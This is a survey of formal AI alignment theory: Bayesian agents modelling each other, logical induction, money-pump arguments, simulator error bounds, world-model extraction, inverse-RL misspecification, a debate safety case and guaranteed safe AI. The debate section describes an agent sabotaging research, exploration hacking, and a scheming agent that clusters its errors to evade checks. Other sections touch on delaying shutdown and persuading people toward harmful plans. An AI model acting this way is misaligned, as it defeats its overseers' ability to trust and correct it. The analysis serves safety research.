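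The failure carries over to agents that a computer can run, because the calculation above needs only two hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not include the mixture ξ, by pairing each environment with a punishing copy and giving the copy more weight. Solomonoff's error bound is harder to carry over, because it applies to a predictor that considers every program, and an approximation that leaves out the right program has no such bound.

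### Agents that model each other

When two copies of AIXI interact, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, but its own behaviour is not computable, so neither copy's hypotheses include the other. A smaller Bayesian agent usually has the same problem, because finding the best response to a set of policies tends to require more computation than any policy in the set.

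An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies that the other agents follow. A 1993 theorem states that Bayesian players who have a grain of truth and know the rules of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how fragile this condition is. In each round a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until betrayed, and then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. Now suppose the set of policies they consider possible also includes tit-for-tat,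 which copies the opponent's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who has defected may gain by cooperating again. None of the original policies does that, so the best response can fall outside the set.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, which can create a paradox. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then output whichever is less likely. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the definition allows any answer when the true probability equals p, which is 1/2 here.

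With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the policies in the set. Bayesian agents may still fail to converge to an equilibrium when they do not know the rules of the environment, because they avoid actions that might be irreversible. Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium.

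The oracle is not computable. A program can produce guesses that converge to its answers, but there is no known rate of convergence from the construction. The construction does show that agents can model each other without contradiction. Even so, a real system facing another of similar size should expect its model of the other to be wrong. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which describe only part of the environment, are one way to allow for this error.

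### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. They treat its probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Each day a slow proof-finding program adds theorems to a list, traders place their orders, and the reasoner sets new prices.

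A trader is any strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. Winnings or losses are possible if they would occur under some assignment of truth values that the theorems listed so far allow. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

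If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and gain 10 cents without knowing what the sentence means, because one of the two will pay a dollar. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. A logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profits from such trades, so its prices converge, and in the limit they obey the axioms of probability. A logical inductor also learns patterns that it can't yet prove. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, its price for "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

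Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved. If a market paid out only on proof, shares in such a sentence and shares in its negation would both be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this by valuing shares across all consistent assignments of truth values, so the two prices can still add up to $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard. It combines all the traders into one, with limited budgets, and on each day n searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, so its total gain stays below $1. Traders must vary their orders continuously with the price. If they could switch abruptly, they could buy the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, so it would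 have no stable price.

The logical induction criterion is an asymptotic guarantee, so it doesn't constrain what the reasoner does on any particular day. If the prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from a million days. A reasoner could also assign 100% probability to each of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it had time to run the program. The criterion rules this out only if the reasoner keeps making such errors forever.

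No program can compute, for every provable sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past some deadline when the price was still too low. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so we would have a program that decides provability in general, which is impossible.

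Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm has "abysmal runtime", and it cannot prioritize particular questions. The guarantee therefore gives no information about any trained model's beliefs today. The trading test is easier to apply to trained models. If a language model gives a claim 40% and its negation 50%, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing whether the claim is true. Passing is weak evidence of accurate beliefs, since a model that answered 50% to everything would also pass.

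### Money pumps

Similar arguments about trades are supposed to show that an advanced agent will maximize expected utility. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences over lotteries fit expected-utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
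- independence: mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not reverse a preference between them;
- continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap. After swapping A for C, C for B and B for A, the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

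A professor who knew the offers in advance could refuse some of them, so Gustafsson gives a version that works even with foresight. The professor can pay a little at the start to keep A. Otherwise, the dean offers B and, if the professor refuses, offers C. The professor would take C over A at the last offer, so refusing B means ending up with C. The professor would take B over C, so not paying at the start means ending up with B. The professor therefore pays to keep A, even though refusing every offer would have kept it for free.

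Each step depends on the professor preferring one of the two options. In the 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent may neither prefer one option to another nor be indifferent between them, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of the two careers. He calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it does not maximize expected utility.

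Someone could try to exploit this gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose A− is slightly worse than A, and B is comparable to neither. The agent can take A or move on to a choice between B and A−. It may move on because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then take A− because it doesn't prefer B to A−, even though it could have had A. But its preferences never force it to choose this way. If it tossed a coin each time, it would end up with A− a quarter of the time.

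Thornley's agent avoids even this risk by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, it refuses A− and takes B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

Gustafsson maintains that there is a compelling money-pump argument for completeness. It relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once A is no longer available, A− (a slightly worse version of A) must therefore be as acceptable as it would be in a fresh choice against B. An agent with a gap in its preferences may then end up with A− when it could have had A, even though each of its choices was rationally permitted. Gustafsson argues separately against agents that stick to a plan made earlier.

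Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, advanced AI systems may still have incomplete preferences. A designer can give an agent a memory of what it has turned down, and an agent that uses this memory is harder to exploit than one with the same preference gaps that obeys Separability. A better reply to Thornley is that the policy fills the gap, because an agent that has turned down A always chooses B over A−, which amounts to preferring B. But in a fresh choice between B and A− the agent may still take either, so no single ranking of the final outcomes describes its behaviour. A utility function over whole histories would describe it, but one can be found for any behaviour, so assuming one yields no predictions.

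The conclusion that advanced agents will maximize expected utility therefore depends on completeness. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume it. The complete class theorem, sometimes cited instead, links undominated policies to expected utility, but it too assumes complete preferences. Completeness matters for shutdown because an agent with a preferential gap between stopping today and stopping tomorrow need not give up anything to delay stopping.

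Limited computation weakens the argument further. Gustafsson requires the victim to know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. But an agent can't check every sequence in a long series of offers, just as the judge in the debate example couldn't check every game. Even with flawless preferences, it might lose money because it couldn't look far enough ahead. Training penalizes dominated choices only in situations that arise and affect the reward, so it may leave many gaps and even some cycles in the agent's preferences.

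### The cost of agreement

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational Bayesian agents with the same prior must agree once their opinions are common knowledge. Scott Aaronson later showed that reaching approximate agreement takes on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, where ε is the permitted disagreement and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor, regardless of how many states the world has.

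People and AI systems don't start with the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and lets N agents discuss M tasks, each with at most D possible states. Agreement means that their estimates of how good an outcome is are within ε of each other. For one task and two agents, a number of messages of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

is enough. If 100 yes-or-no features describe the state, D is about 10³⁰, while the other term is only 10,000. Unlimited computation doesn't remove this cost, because the agents may need that many messages to arrive at a common prior.

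The formula is only an upper bound. Nayebi also proves a lower bound of order MN² log(1/ε) bits for some tasks. With two agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 5.6 bits per task, or about 700 kilobytes for a million tasks. It makes communication a barrier only if the number of distinct tasks is astronomical. The factor N² also appears too high, because the proof counts bits separately for every pair of agents, although one message can serve many pairs. In the paper's example, where the agents estimate a sum, 100 agents could pass a running total along a line and back in 198 messages. Nayebi has since derived lower bounds that grow with D, but they require further assumptions about how the agents communicate.

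For agents with limited computation, Nayebi counts the time needed to evaluate an outcome and to sample from another agent's beliefs, measured separately for people and machines, and allows noisy messages. Agreement remains possible with high probability, but the time needed to reach it now grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks, so it may no longer be practical. If that time doubled with each extra state, adding 100 states would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Restricting the discussion to a few tasks with few relevant states would help under both sets of assumptions.

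Two parties can also agree in this sense when both are wrong. If an AI system estimates the value of a harmful plan at 0.9 and persuades a person to accept that estimate, they agree perfectly.

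## Error terms: how a conclusion weakens as its assumptions fail

Few assumptions hold exactly for a trained system, but some nearly hold. A theorem is more useful if it includes an error term, a formula for how far off the conclusion can be when an assumption is off by a given amount.

### The simulation lemma

Developers often evaluate a policy in a simulator whose probabilities are slightly wrong. For one state and action, add up the absolute differences between the simulator's probability and the true probability of each next state. Let d be the largest such sum over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator has them right, the policy's value in the simulator differs from its true value by at most

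γd/(2(1−γ)²).

An agent can collect a reward of at most 1 per step, so the largest possible value is 1/(1−γ). With d = 0.01, the lemma limits the difference to 4.5% of this maximum at γ = 0.9 and 49.5% at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999 the limit is about 500%, which is vacuous.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the usual proof. It lets the simulator send another d/2 of the total probability to the wrong states at every step, so with d = 0.01 all the probability would be in the wrong place after 200 steps. In fact, each step can misplace at most d/2 of the probability that was still in the right place, and at least 37% is still right after 200 steps. Counting this way gives a limit of

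1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2)),

which is 4.3% of the maximum at γ = 0.9, 33.1% at 0.99 and 83.3% at 0.999.

This bound cannot be lowered, because some cases reach it. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a state it never leaves, but the simulator gives it a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state where it earns nothing forever. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 100 and the simulator's value is 66.9, so the difference is exactly the 33.1% that the bound allows.

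An example like this provides a matching lower bound, which shows that the upper bound is not just the result of a clumsy proof, as the original lemma's was at γ = 0.999. A smaller error therefore requires an extra assumption or a better simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws this conclusion and looks for improvement in the objective used to train the simulator.

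A matching lower bound describes the worst environment, and the error may be much smaller in others. Suppose the agent earns 1 in one of two states, and each step lands in that state with probability 0.5, wherever the agent was before. If the simulator uses 0.505 instead, d is again 0.01. But errors don't build up, because each step is independent of the last, and the simulator's value is off by only about 0.5% of the maximum even at γ = 0.999.

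Developers may also use the simulator to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the bound above. This doubled bound is 8.6% of the maximum at γ = 0.9, but more than 100% at γ = 0.999. Their two-state example compares one policy in two models, so it does not show that the doubled bound is the smallest possible.

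Errors in the reward affect values less than errors in the transitions do. If the simulator's transitions are exact and its rewards are off by at most 0.01, values are off by at most 1% of the maximum at any γ. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison. It also gives a version of the lemma that uses the simulator's average error on its training data. This version needs a second term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data, similar to the term in the shift bounds for tests.

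### Causal models from adaptable agents

Some safety proposals rely on an accurate model of the world, which developers could use to check an agent's plans. Two theorems from Google DeepMind imply that a sufficiently capable agent already contains such a model, and both include error terms.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to decide well after its environment changes, if it is told what changed. The agent makes one decision after seeing part of the environment. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient, which is worth 1 if the patient is ill and −1 if not, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Normally 20% of patients are ill, but an infection now makes each patient ill with probability p, whatever their previous health. The doctor should start treating everyone when the chance of illness reaches 0.5, which happens at p = 0.375 because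 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. An observer who sees the doctor switch at 0.375 can calculate the original 20%.

The theorem extends this idea to every variable that influences the agent's utility. If the agent chooses optimally after every change that alters variables without regard to the values of other variables, and after every random mixture of such changes, its choices determine which variables cause which others, and with what probabilities.

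An observer who studies an imperfect agent recovers an approximate causal model. If the doctor's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.02, the switch can come anywhere between p = 0.3625 and p = 0.3875, and the observer's estimate lies between 18.4% and 21.6%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the shortfall for small shortfalls, although the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to choose approximately well.

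The theorem covers "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require exact coincidences. Suppose a variable X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and the utility is the agent's decision plus Y. Changing X never changes the best decision, so we can't learn anything about X from the agent's choices. If X shifted the average utility of the decisions very slightly, the theorem would apply, but an agent that fell slightly short of optimal could still ignore X.

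The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to any environment variable, which is demanding. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers classifying an image but not controlling a robot. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

### World models from agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps. The environment is fully observed, with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to reach every state from every other. The warehouse corridor would fail this last condition because the task ends at either shelf.

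A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem says that anyone who can ask what the agent would do for different goals can estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

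√(2p(1−p)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets to estimate a probability. Suppose a robot's step succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot has to make 50 attempts, which is a goal of depth 101. Before starting, it must commit to either at most k successes or more than k. As k increases, the best agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 45, and dividing 45 by 50 gives the correct probability. An agent with a failure rate of 50% must switch at 44, 45 or 46, so the estimate is between 88% and 92%. The theorem's general bound allows an error of 6 percentage points.

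The error bound shrinks with the square root of the depth, so greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 7.5 points at depth 101 and 0.75 points at depth 10,001. With a failure rate of 90%, the bounds are 22 and 2.2 points. An agent that often fails at very long tasks can still reveal an accurate model if its success rate on every task is at least a tenth of the best possible.

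A model extracted from an agent's choices can miss rare events. If a step has a 0.1% chance of breaking the machine, 50 attempts will pass without a breakage 95% of the time. A good agent therefore bets on no breakages, and the estimated chance of a breakage is zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited goals need not learn rare transitions. This makes extracted models less useful for checking plans, because a rare transition may matter most.

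At depth 1, the conclusion fails completely. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, if every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever that effect is.

The theorem also says nothing about how the agent uses the information in its policy, or whether it uses a model to plan.

### Average failures and random choices

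If an agent always fails on even one goal, δ equals 1 and the bound becomes useless. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the extracted models were still fairly accurate. At depth 50, the average error was 15.7 points for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 3.4 points for those trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the test shows that the extraction method tolerates failures, but not that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

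Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that needs only a low average failure rate over the bets. For one setting of a free parameter, the average error is at most 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average failure rate, apart from a term of order 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. With 10,000 attempts and an average failure rate of 5%, the bound is about 9 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from the failures. Increasing N at the same failure rate doesn't reduce those 7.5 points, because an agent could fail every bet involving 5% of the transitions and none of the others. Its choices would then reveal nothing reliable about that 5%.

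Nayebi's version also covers agents that choose at random, as most language models do when they sample their answers. Randomness matters more for a guarantee that covers each transition separately. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, obtains one only for failure rates below 50%. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time whatever p is. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, so the agent's failure rate never exceeds 50%, yet p can't be inferred from its choices. With 10,000 attempts and p = 0.5, Cifuentes's error bound is 1.4 percentage points at a failure rate of 49% and 1.8 at 49.9%, but there is no bound at 50%.

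Cifuentes extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, while Nayebi says that for such agents, low regret is not enough to recover the transition probabilities. The two results are compatible because Cifuentes and Nayebi define success differently. Cifuentes's goals refer to the true state, so even a blind agent has to know the probabilities to choose the better bet. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing them. Nayebi's tests use observations, and he proves instead that the agent's memory must separate histories that lead to different predictions on those tests.

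### Slightly wrong models of human choice

Richens and colleagues infer the environment from an agent's goals and choices. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goals, and its errors can be much less predictable. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests that if the observer's model of how people choose is even very slightly wrong, the inferred reward can have very large errors.

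A model of how people choose is ε-robust to an alternative model if an observer who uses the first always infers a reward within ε of the true one when people choose according to the alternative. The first model must also be able to explain every behaviour that the alternative can produce. This definition requires a measure of distance between reward functions. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because multiplying a reward by 10 creates a large distance without changing which policies are better.

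Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC. It ignores changes to a reward that cannot affect the comparison of any two policies, scales both rewards to the same size, and then takes half of the remaining distance. The result is between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Suppose a robot faces the same choice among three options at every step, and their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. STARC subtracts the average from each set of rewards before scaling:

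| Inferred rewards | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

*STARC* (2023) proves that this distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly. Any other measure with the same guarantees is within constant factors of it. But the distance is defined for one environment and discount factor. The two sets of rewards in the chute example have a distance of 0 while the chute splits parcels evenly, but they rank policies differently once the split changes.

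A tiny modelling error can produce the largest possible STARC distance. Suppose a person chooses between two options under the noise model described earlier, with λ = 1. If the first option is better by 0.001, they choose it 50.025% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.001, 49.975%. An unmodelled habit that shifts their choices by 0.05 percentage points can therefore reverse the inferred preference and give a distance of 1. This mistake does little harm if the person really is almost indifferent. But a very noisy person with strong preferences would choose in almost the same way, and the mistake could then do a lot of harm.

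Prior knowledge can make the inference more robust. If the observer knows that one option is better by at least 1, but not which one, the person will choose the better option at least 73% of the time, so a shift of 0.05 points cannot reverse the inference.

Errors also matter when choices are almost certain. Suppose a worker considers an injury 20 points worse than finishing a job safely. The model predicts that the worker will choose the injury about twice in a billion choices. If slips cause injury once in 1,000 jobs, an observer who treats every outcome as a choice infers that the worker considers it only 6.9 points worse. An AI system considers a plan with a 1% chance of injury and a 99% chance of an outcome 0.1 points better than finishing safely. Relative to finishing safely, the plan is worth −0.10 points to the worker, but the system values it at +0.03 and goes ahead.

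The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. A worker who never takes the lift may dislike it, or the lift may be broken. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that this mistake is catastrophic in some cases.

### Stable, barely stable and discontinuous conclusions

One can test how a conclusion depends on an assumption by violating the assumption slightly, looking for the example that changes the conclusion most, and repeating with smaller violations. If the largest change shrinks towards zero, the conclusion is stable. In the simulation lemma at γ = 0.9, reducing d from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the largest error from 4.3% to 0.4% of the maximum value.

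A stable conclusion can still have an error constant too large to be useful. At a discount factor of γ = 0.999, the largest error is 83% for a simulator error of d = 0.01, 33% for d = 0.001 and 4.8% for d = 0.0001. The error vanishes as the simulator improves, but keeping it small requires almost perfect transition probabilities, which is unrealistic for a busy warehouse. Developers can check for this problem by putting the system's actual error and time horizon into the bound, then looking for an example that reaches it. Such an example shows that no better proof can lower the bound, but if nobody has found one, a better proof might.

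A conclusion is discontinuous if the largest possible change in it doesn't shrink as the violation of the assumption shrinks. In the two-option example, cutting the habit's effect from 0.05 points to 0.005 doesn't help, because the same reversal occurs for a person whose preference is also ten times weaker. The KL penalty on a heavy-tailed reward fails in the same way at any divergence above zero. One family of counterexamples is enough to prove discontinuity, but showing stability takes a proof that covers every small violation, because examples can miss a worse case.

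Sometimes the discontinuity comes from how the theorem states its conclusion. A proxy can be hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition and still cause almost no loss. The corridor robot's best route changes abruptly as slipping gets worse, but near that change the two routes have almost the same value. Restating such a conclusion as an upper bound on the loss removes the discontinuity.

In other cases, an extra assumption restores stability. In the injury example, a slip rate of 0.1% can hide a dislike of any size, so the error in the inferred reward has no limit. If the observer knows that one of the two outcomes is at most 20 points worse than the other, the error shrinks to zero as the slip rate does, but for very small slip rates it can be up to about 485 million times that rate. If the difference is at most 1 point, the factor is about 5.

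## Checking and reporting a theorem's fit to a real system

An error term is useful only once someone has measured the quantities in it. Connecting a theorem to a particular system takes five steps:

1. List every assumption, including any that the proof needs but the statement leaves out.
2. For each assumption, find a measurement that would show how badly it fails.
3. Make the measurements on the system itself.
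4. Put the results into the bound and check whether it still excludes anything.
5. Work out something the theorem predicts about the trained system, and test it.

Sometimes researchers can measure only a substitute for the quantity they need. Kwa and colleagues, for example, needed the tails of a reward model's error but could measure only the tails of its score. Testing a theorem's prediction can expose a false assumption that nobody listed. A successful test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the system may behave as predicted for another reason. For example, Rainbow did not tamper with the off switch, as the theorem for Q-learning predicts, even though it used a neural network and the theorem requires a lookup table.

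### A safety case for a research agent

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The developer trains the agent through debate and continues this training while the agent is in use. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The main danger they examine is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

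The argument depends on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What theorems cover |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and proof that the debaters are not holding back | At most, that an efficient equilibrium exists |
| At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof about the protocol, accurate judges and stable arguments | That debate gives the same answers as an exhaustive debate, if arguments are stable |
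| The error rate stays below ε during use | Evidence that continued training works as intended | A limit on total loss, given a perfect reward signal |
| An error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes | Analysis of how the agent could do harm | Nothing |

The claim about training has the weakest support. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that computers can find equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games quickly, but they note that their game is not tabular. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. They don't yet know how to rule it out.

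One of their suggestions is to test the equilibrium claim by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward falls sharply, the pair had not reached an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the second debater may have found nothing to exploit, or it may be holding back too.

The claim about correctness depends on judges having no large systematic errors, since random errors should average out in training. A developer could run trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known. If the judges made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, their error rate would be at most about 1% with 95% confidence. But Buhl and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for questions whose answers nobody can check. Debaters also influence which questions reach the judge, so a judge who errs on 1% of typical questions could err on most of the questions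 that a dishonest debater steers towards.

Even if each judge answers accurately, an argument can reach a false conclusion by combining their answers badly. Suppose a debater claims that a new training method improves accuracy and reduces cost. In one part of the argument, "accuracy" means accuracy on the training data, and in another it means accuracy on new data. A judge who sees only one part finds nothing wrong. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate, the protocol they have in mind, does not penalize shifting a word's meaning in this way, though some other protocols do.

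For the deployment claims, they give a limit on the total loss over T decisions, which is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ is the debate's error rate. If the omitted constants are 1, ε′ is 1% and k is 100, the average loss per decision after a million decisions is at most 0.11ρ, and slow retraining accounts for 0.10ρ of that bound. After ten billion decisions, the bound is 0.011ρ, nearly all of it from the debate's error rate. More use and retraining cannot lower the bound below 0.01ρ. A real safety case would also have to calculate the constants.

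The developer must also show that the agent can't take enough bad actions in one run to carry out sabotage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10, and if errors were independent, the chance of 50 or more would be below one in a billion billion. But a scheming agent could make no errors in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1%, and sabotage would succeed in 20% of runs. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating the expected number of bad actions, but this is not enough without a limit on how errors cluster.

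Their final check has a similar weakness. The developer uses the agent's paper only if it survives several debates. If each debate passes a false paper 10% of the time, five independent debates will all pass it once in 100,000 times. But if the same bias misleads the judges in every debate, the rate stays at 10%.

The argument requires all four claims to be true. If each has a probability of 90%, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 60%, depending on how they are related. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They see the sketch mainly as a way to identify missing evidence, and it does this well.

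*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally. It argues that alignment researchers tend to write a safety case after development to justify deployment, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the system and how to keep training it during use.

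### Guarantees relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose stating assumptions about the world as part of the proof. Developers supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

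World models can range from trained black-box simulators to causal models that experts have audited, or even models proved to be valid simplifications of physics. Some specifications need no world model, such as the requirement that a program never output a stored password, because the proof concerns only the program. Proving that a chatbot's advice never injures anyone, however, requires a model of what people will do with the advice.

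The guarantee becomes weaker if the world model may be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this lower bound is 37% when ε = 0.001 and 90% when ε = 0.0001. Confirming the smaller error rate by observation would take about 30,000 independent checks without a mismatch, in situations like those the system will face.

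Critics doubt that good enough world models are possible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) notes that engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

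Dickson also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter objected that the aim is to verify narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. Verifying such a property is much more realistic, but it protects only against the pathogens specified.

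Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather study the threats directly. He also warns against proofs that treat the numbers in a neural network as real numbers. In the 16-bit floating-point arithmetic that many networks use, 2,048 + 1 equals 2,048, so the conclusion of a proof that relies on x + 1 being greater than x can fail when the network runs on a computer.

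*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen. For example, a model for a self-driving car might let pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A proof of safety would cover every walking pedestrian without predicting where any of them will go, but it would not cover someone sprinting. Allowing for sprinters would force the car to drive more slowly. Soundness is therefore easier to achieve than precision, but it can make a system less useful, and developers still have to show that the model covers everything that can happen.

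The reply also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer backup system when they differ. Another suggestion is to verify only a few steps at a time. By the formula above, ten steps with ε = 0.001 are safe with probability 99%, but the probability falls to 37% over 100 such periods in a row. Short periods therefore help only if the checks between them catch errors in the model. A monitor can catch gradual errors, but the first sign of an error may be an irreversible accident.

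Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that people can't audit. They also point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This gives critics something definite to test, but it doesn't make the beliefs more accurate.

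The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59m to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach and initially led by Dalrymple. The original plan was to demonstrate powerful AI working under mathematical guarantees and build agreement that such systems should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialist team to develop them.

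In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, moved the £18m intended for that work into tools for formal modelling and proof. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects with £22m of funding. ARIA gave other reasons for these changes, so they are not evidence that the critics were right about world models. But the new focus does suit formal proof better, because a proof about software needs few assumptions about people or physics. Verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter.

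### What authors should report

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that asks whether they have stated all the assumptions behind each theoretical result and given a complete proof. An author can truthfully answer yes even when no real system meets the assumptions. The checklist's item on limitations encourages authors to consider how their assumptions might fail in practice, but it doesn't require them to measure anything.

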